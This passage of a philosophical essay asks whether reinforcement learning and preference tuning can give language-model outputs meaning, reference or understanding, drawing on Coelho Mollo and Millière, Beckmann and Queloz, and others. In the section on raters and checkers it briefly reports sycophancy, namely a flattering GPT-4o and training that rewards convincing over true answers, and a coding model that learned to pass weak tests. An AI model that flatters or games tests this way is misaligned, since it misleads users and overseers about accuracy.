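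Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a meaning also requires an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. During RL, a model that began using "Napoleon" for an aardvark would normally lose reward, so training pushes it to use words as other people do. It is unclear whether this pressure can replace an intention. Pretraining exerts a similar pressure, so RL would at most strengthen the case that models can borrow meanings.

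Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output, so their conclusion doesn't imply that the output is useless or unreliable. It also doesn't rule out that the model understands language, because it concerns what the model's words mean, and a system could in principle understand a language without being able to say anything meaningful in it.

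### Can a reward connect words to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière give the main reply that deals directly with this kind of training. They first posted their paper in 2023 and have revised it since. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), appeared in the journal Philosophy and the Mind Sciences in February 2026. It sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world:

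1. The state carries information about the thing, through some chain of causes.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire, but that isn't its function, so it can't be wrong about fire. A heart does have a function. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept animals alive, so a heart that stops pumping has failed. Similarly, an internal state with the function of tracking uranium can be wrong about uranium, and the possibility of error is part of what it takes to mean something.

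Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through text written by people who have interacted with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium and can talk about it only because others have told them about it.

The second condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, success means predicting the next token, which is a fact about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference tuning introduces a different standard. They imagine judges who rank responses only by how true they are, and training that makes the preferred responses more likely. The training would preserve and strengthen internal states that helped the model get the facts right, and so give those states the function of tracking the facts. In a Brains Blog post about the final version of their paper, they call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward one.

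They are more tentative about whether text prediction alone can produce understanding. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal record of the board. When researchers changed a piece in that record, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This result may not extend to most text, which lacks Othello's strict rules.

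The argument from preference tuning doesn't require RL to add new abilities, so it is compatible with the sharpening claim. Natural selection works on variants that already exist, and training on rewards could similarly give an existing state a function by making the model rely on it.

On this theory, a state gains a connection to the world only if selection favours it for the information it carries. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics scores, but they couldn't favour a state for tracking the truth. That training could therefore improve the model's answers without giving its words any new connection to the world.

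Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model that, by chance, has exactly the same weights as a trained one. The two models would behave identically, but in their view only the trained model's states would refer to anything, because only that model has the right history. No benchmark could therefore detect reference in this sense from a model's answers.

### Raters and checkers

The imagined judges rank answers by truth, but real raters can only go by what they believe. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. She knows the facts in 60 cases and picks the true answer. In the other 40 she picks the more confident answer, which is true half the time. Training would favour a model that always gave the answer she found more convincing, which would win all 100 comparisons, over one that always gave the true answer, which would win 80.

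Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their argument to preference tuning that uses factual accuracy as an explicit criterion. This restriction helps, but raters who are asked to prefer accurate answers can't always recognise false ones. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o shows that human approval can reward something other than accuracy.

This objection bears more on what the internal states refer to than on whether they refer to anything. If training favoured a state because it helped to convince raters, its function may be to track what raters find convincing, which is still a fact about the world. But when such a model writes about uranium, the states behind its answer may track people's reactions as well as uranium. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's states may track features that matter for reward but match no human concept.

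The argument applies better to automatic checks than to human preferences, although it was built around preferences. A program that crashes fails its test even if its comments are persuasive, and the proof checker Lean rejects an invalid proof even if it looks elegant. Training on these checks must therefore favour internal states that help the model produce something that works.

The checks have gaps. For example, the programming model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained learned to write code that passed simple tests but failed others.

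The larger limitation is that reliable checks exist mainly for mathematics and code. These checks could give a model's states the function of tracking numbers or the behaviour of programs, but they have little to do with water, uranium or coconuts. RL with checks therefore gives a stronger connection than RLHF does, but to fewer subjects, since RLHF covers almost all of them. Robots could extend the range. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics as a model whose training combines perception, action and success at a task.

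Other philosophers are divided about the theory. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that reference to the world is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) takes the middle position that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on human language.

A reader objects in a comment under the blog post that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree, because they say they aren't arguing that models understand anything. If their argument works, it refutes the claim that text and rewards could never make a word refer to anything, which is one reason for saying that models can't understand.

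### Understanding in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz make a case for understanding in language models, based on the connection account and on research into what happens inside the models. They distinguish three levels of understanding.

Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were all to that bridge, so it wasn't simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. It also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

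The next level is an internal picture of the world, which links such concepts into facts. For example, it links the concept of Michael Jordan to the concept of a basketball player.

Principled understanding, the highest level, means replacing many memorised facts with a rule that connects them. The main evidence that models can do this is grokking, in which a model that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly begins to solve new ones. Its internal workings usually become simpler at the same time.

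The same model often contains both these mechanisms and crude shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think it is better to ask which mechanism a model uses for a particular task than whether it understands in general. Their view fits o3's results on ConceptARC, where only some of its correct answers came with the intended rule.

Much of their argument concerns what next-token prediction can produce, and little of it applies to what RL adds. RL could increase understanding in their sense by making a model rely on a general rule instead of a shortcut, even if the base model already contained both. But rewarding right answers also reinforces any shortcut that produces them. The longer-lasting arithmetic features that Du and colleagues found after RL are at most weak evidence of a move towards general rules. A better test would identify the mechanism behind a model's answers to the same problems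 before and after RL, then check whether the new mechanism still works when the facts in the problems change.

None of this would persuade Searle. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said he understood English best, French less well and German less still. But he wrote that a computer's understanding "is zero." Whatever mechanism researchers find in a model, the man in the room could carry it out by hand. Beckmann and Queloz have a much better answer to critics who say that models only store statistics about which words follow which, because that is a claim about the mechanism, and researchers can check it.

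### Rumours and reasons

Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, thinks critics who follow Searle are too quick to call a model's output meaningless. In a passage quoted in the blog post *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, he complains that people use the phrase "but they don't even know what they're saying" to dismiss a model's ability to communicate and reason without examining the processes behind it.

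According to the post's summary, Wolfendale agrees that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world. He compares their output to rumours. A rumour can come from many people without any of them intending its final form, yet we can interpret it, question it and trace its source. He also points out that most of us talk meaningfully about black holes or bowel cancer by relying on experts. He thinks people differ from current models because we can ask people for their reasons, and their views can change as a result.

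The comparison with rumour is a good reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because a rumour seems to mean something even if nobody intended exactly that. But the comparison fits pretraining better than RL. When a model trained with RL writes a new proof, it isn't repeating what people have said, and the proof is valid whether or not anyone has heard it before. The demand for reasons is a harder test for RL, because rewarding correct answers doesn't train a model to give its real reasons for them.

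### McDermott's warning

The words researchers choose can make a program look as if it understands. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to prove. As *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts, McDermott suggested calling the loop something like "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood.

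Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the warning to the names of tests. MMLU, for example, stands for "Massive Multitask Language Understanding", but the test mostly requires recall. The terms "reasoning model" and "thinking trace" can mislead in the same way, and so can "reward", which suggests that the model receives something it wants.

McDermott was criticising people who claimed too much, but words can also make a denial look better supported than it is. Calling a model a "parrot", or saying that it "just" fits text to a reward, denies that it understands without giving an argument. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend the view that language models think, call this kind of critic the "Just an X" sceptic. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) also criticises attempts to debunk the idea that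 language models have minds.

McDermott's remedy of replacing a suggestive name with a meaningless one applies both to the claim that RL teaches models and to the claim that it only fits their text to a reward. Suppose we call RL fine-tuning "G0034" and describe it as a procedure that makes high-scoring responses more likely. We can't tell from that description whether the resulting model uses a rule or a shortcut, or whether its internal states refer to anything.

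The burden of proof is somewhat heavier for people who claim that a program understands, since most programs plainly understand nothing. But the claim that no amount of training on rewards could ever produce understanding is also a strong one. Searle, Bender and Koller, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye all argue for their conclusions, so McDermott's warning applies not to them but to people who repeat the conclusion as a description of how the training works.
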